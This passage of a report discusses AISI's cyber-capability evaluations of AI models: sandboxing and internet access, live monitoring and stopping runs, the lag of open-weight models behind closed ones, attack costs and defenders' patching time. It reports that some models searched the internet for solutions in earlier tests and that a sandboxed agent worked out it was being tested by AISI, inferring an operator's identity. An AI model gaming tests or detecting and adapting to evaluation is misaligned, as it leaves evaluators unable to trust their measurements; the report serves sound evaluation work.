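AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* warned in August 2025 that models become harder to evaluate safely as they become more capable. Cutting off the internet is an obvious precaution, but AISI allowed access because real attackers have it. Without internet access, a model can't look up documentation or download a tool, so its score may understate what it could do for an attacker.

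Isolation also improves the measurement by preventing models from searching the internet for solutions, as some did in AISI's earlier tests. The best compromise may be a fixed local copy of ordinary documentation and software, which would give every model the same help without giving it access to outside systems it could attack. Such a copy would take work to build and update, and it would still omit anything a real attacker might find that the testers had not thought to include.

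A model may recognise a test even when it runs in isolation. In April 2026 AISI put an agent in a sandbox on its research platform and tried to conceal where it was. The agent still named the institute, inferred the identity of a human operator and reconstructed part of AISI's research timeline. A more closed and closely watched environment could be easier to recognise as a test, which would make the model's score harder to interpret.

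Live monitoring reduces realism less, since a monitor that only watches doesn't change the task. Deciding when to stop a run is harder. Stopping too early can end an attempt that might have succeeded by legitimate means, but by the time a late stop takes effect, the run may already have affected somebody outside the test. Testers need to record runs that were cut off separately from failures, or the safer setup will make models look weaker.

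AISI's pause lasted about two months. At the growth rate AISI estimated in February, the best models' time horizon for hacking would grow by 34% in that time (2^(2/4.7) ≈ 1.34). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during the pause, and AISI published simulated tests of the model's behaviour before the pause ended. AISI had therefore not stopped all its work on new models, but it had paused the kind of test that was already hardest to keep up to date.

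### How long can a late discovery be afforded?

Discovering a cyber ability late does less damage while only closed models have it, because their developers can still restrict or withdraw them. The time until an open-weight model catches up (the open-weight delay) is therefore roughly how long defenders have to prepare.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by comparing an open-weight model's release date with that of the closed model it matches. Open-weight models from January to September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind. In July 2026, AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months.

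Those two numbers come from different tests, not from uncertainty in a single estimate. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On AISI's ranges, it got only about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open-weight model in the study, was five months behind on the short tasks. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already seven months old and had not been a frontier model, so DeepSeek's lag there was longer than the headline figure suggests.

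AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence because it has so few of them. It also thinks its setup slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to maximize their performance. The true delay could be a little shorter than four months for some skills.

Price matters too. A range attempt of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with V4-Pro. The extra attempts would help with a step that V4-Pro completes occasionally, but not with one it can never complete.

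In its December update, AISI concluded that the delay had broadly held while open-weight models had become more capable. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro four months after the release of Claude Mythos 5, the model it matched, and published the weights a month later. Martin reports that each successful attack with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. In July AISI had cautioned that it couldn't predict from its figures whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that closed models made in the spring. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results suggest that they could, at least on these ranges.

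The delay makes it possible to say what a late discovery costs. The table shows how many months defenders have between the discovery of an ability and its arrival in an open-weight model:

| Open-weight delay | Found a month before release | Found at release | Found two months after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 11 | 10 | 8 |
| 7 months | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 months | 5 | 4 | 2 |

If defenders need three months to fix the most exposed software, a ten-month delay would let them finish in time even if testers were wrong for the first seven months after release. With a four-month delay, testers could be wrong for only one month. A two-month pause in testing would therefore leave defenders enough time in the first case but not in the second. OpenAI's warning about Astra came 27 days before the release began, which helps much more when the delay is four months than when it is ten.

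In practice, defenders finish patching at different times, and some devices never get a patch. The delay before open-weight models match closed ones is an estimate based on a few models. It disappears if someone steals a closed model's parameters, and a closed model can do harm during the delay if its safeguards fail. If the delay stays at 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model would match GPT-6 Astra, and so perhaps solve Zero Energy, between January and April 2027.
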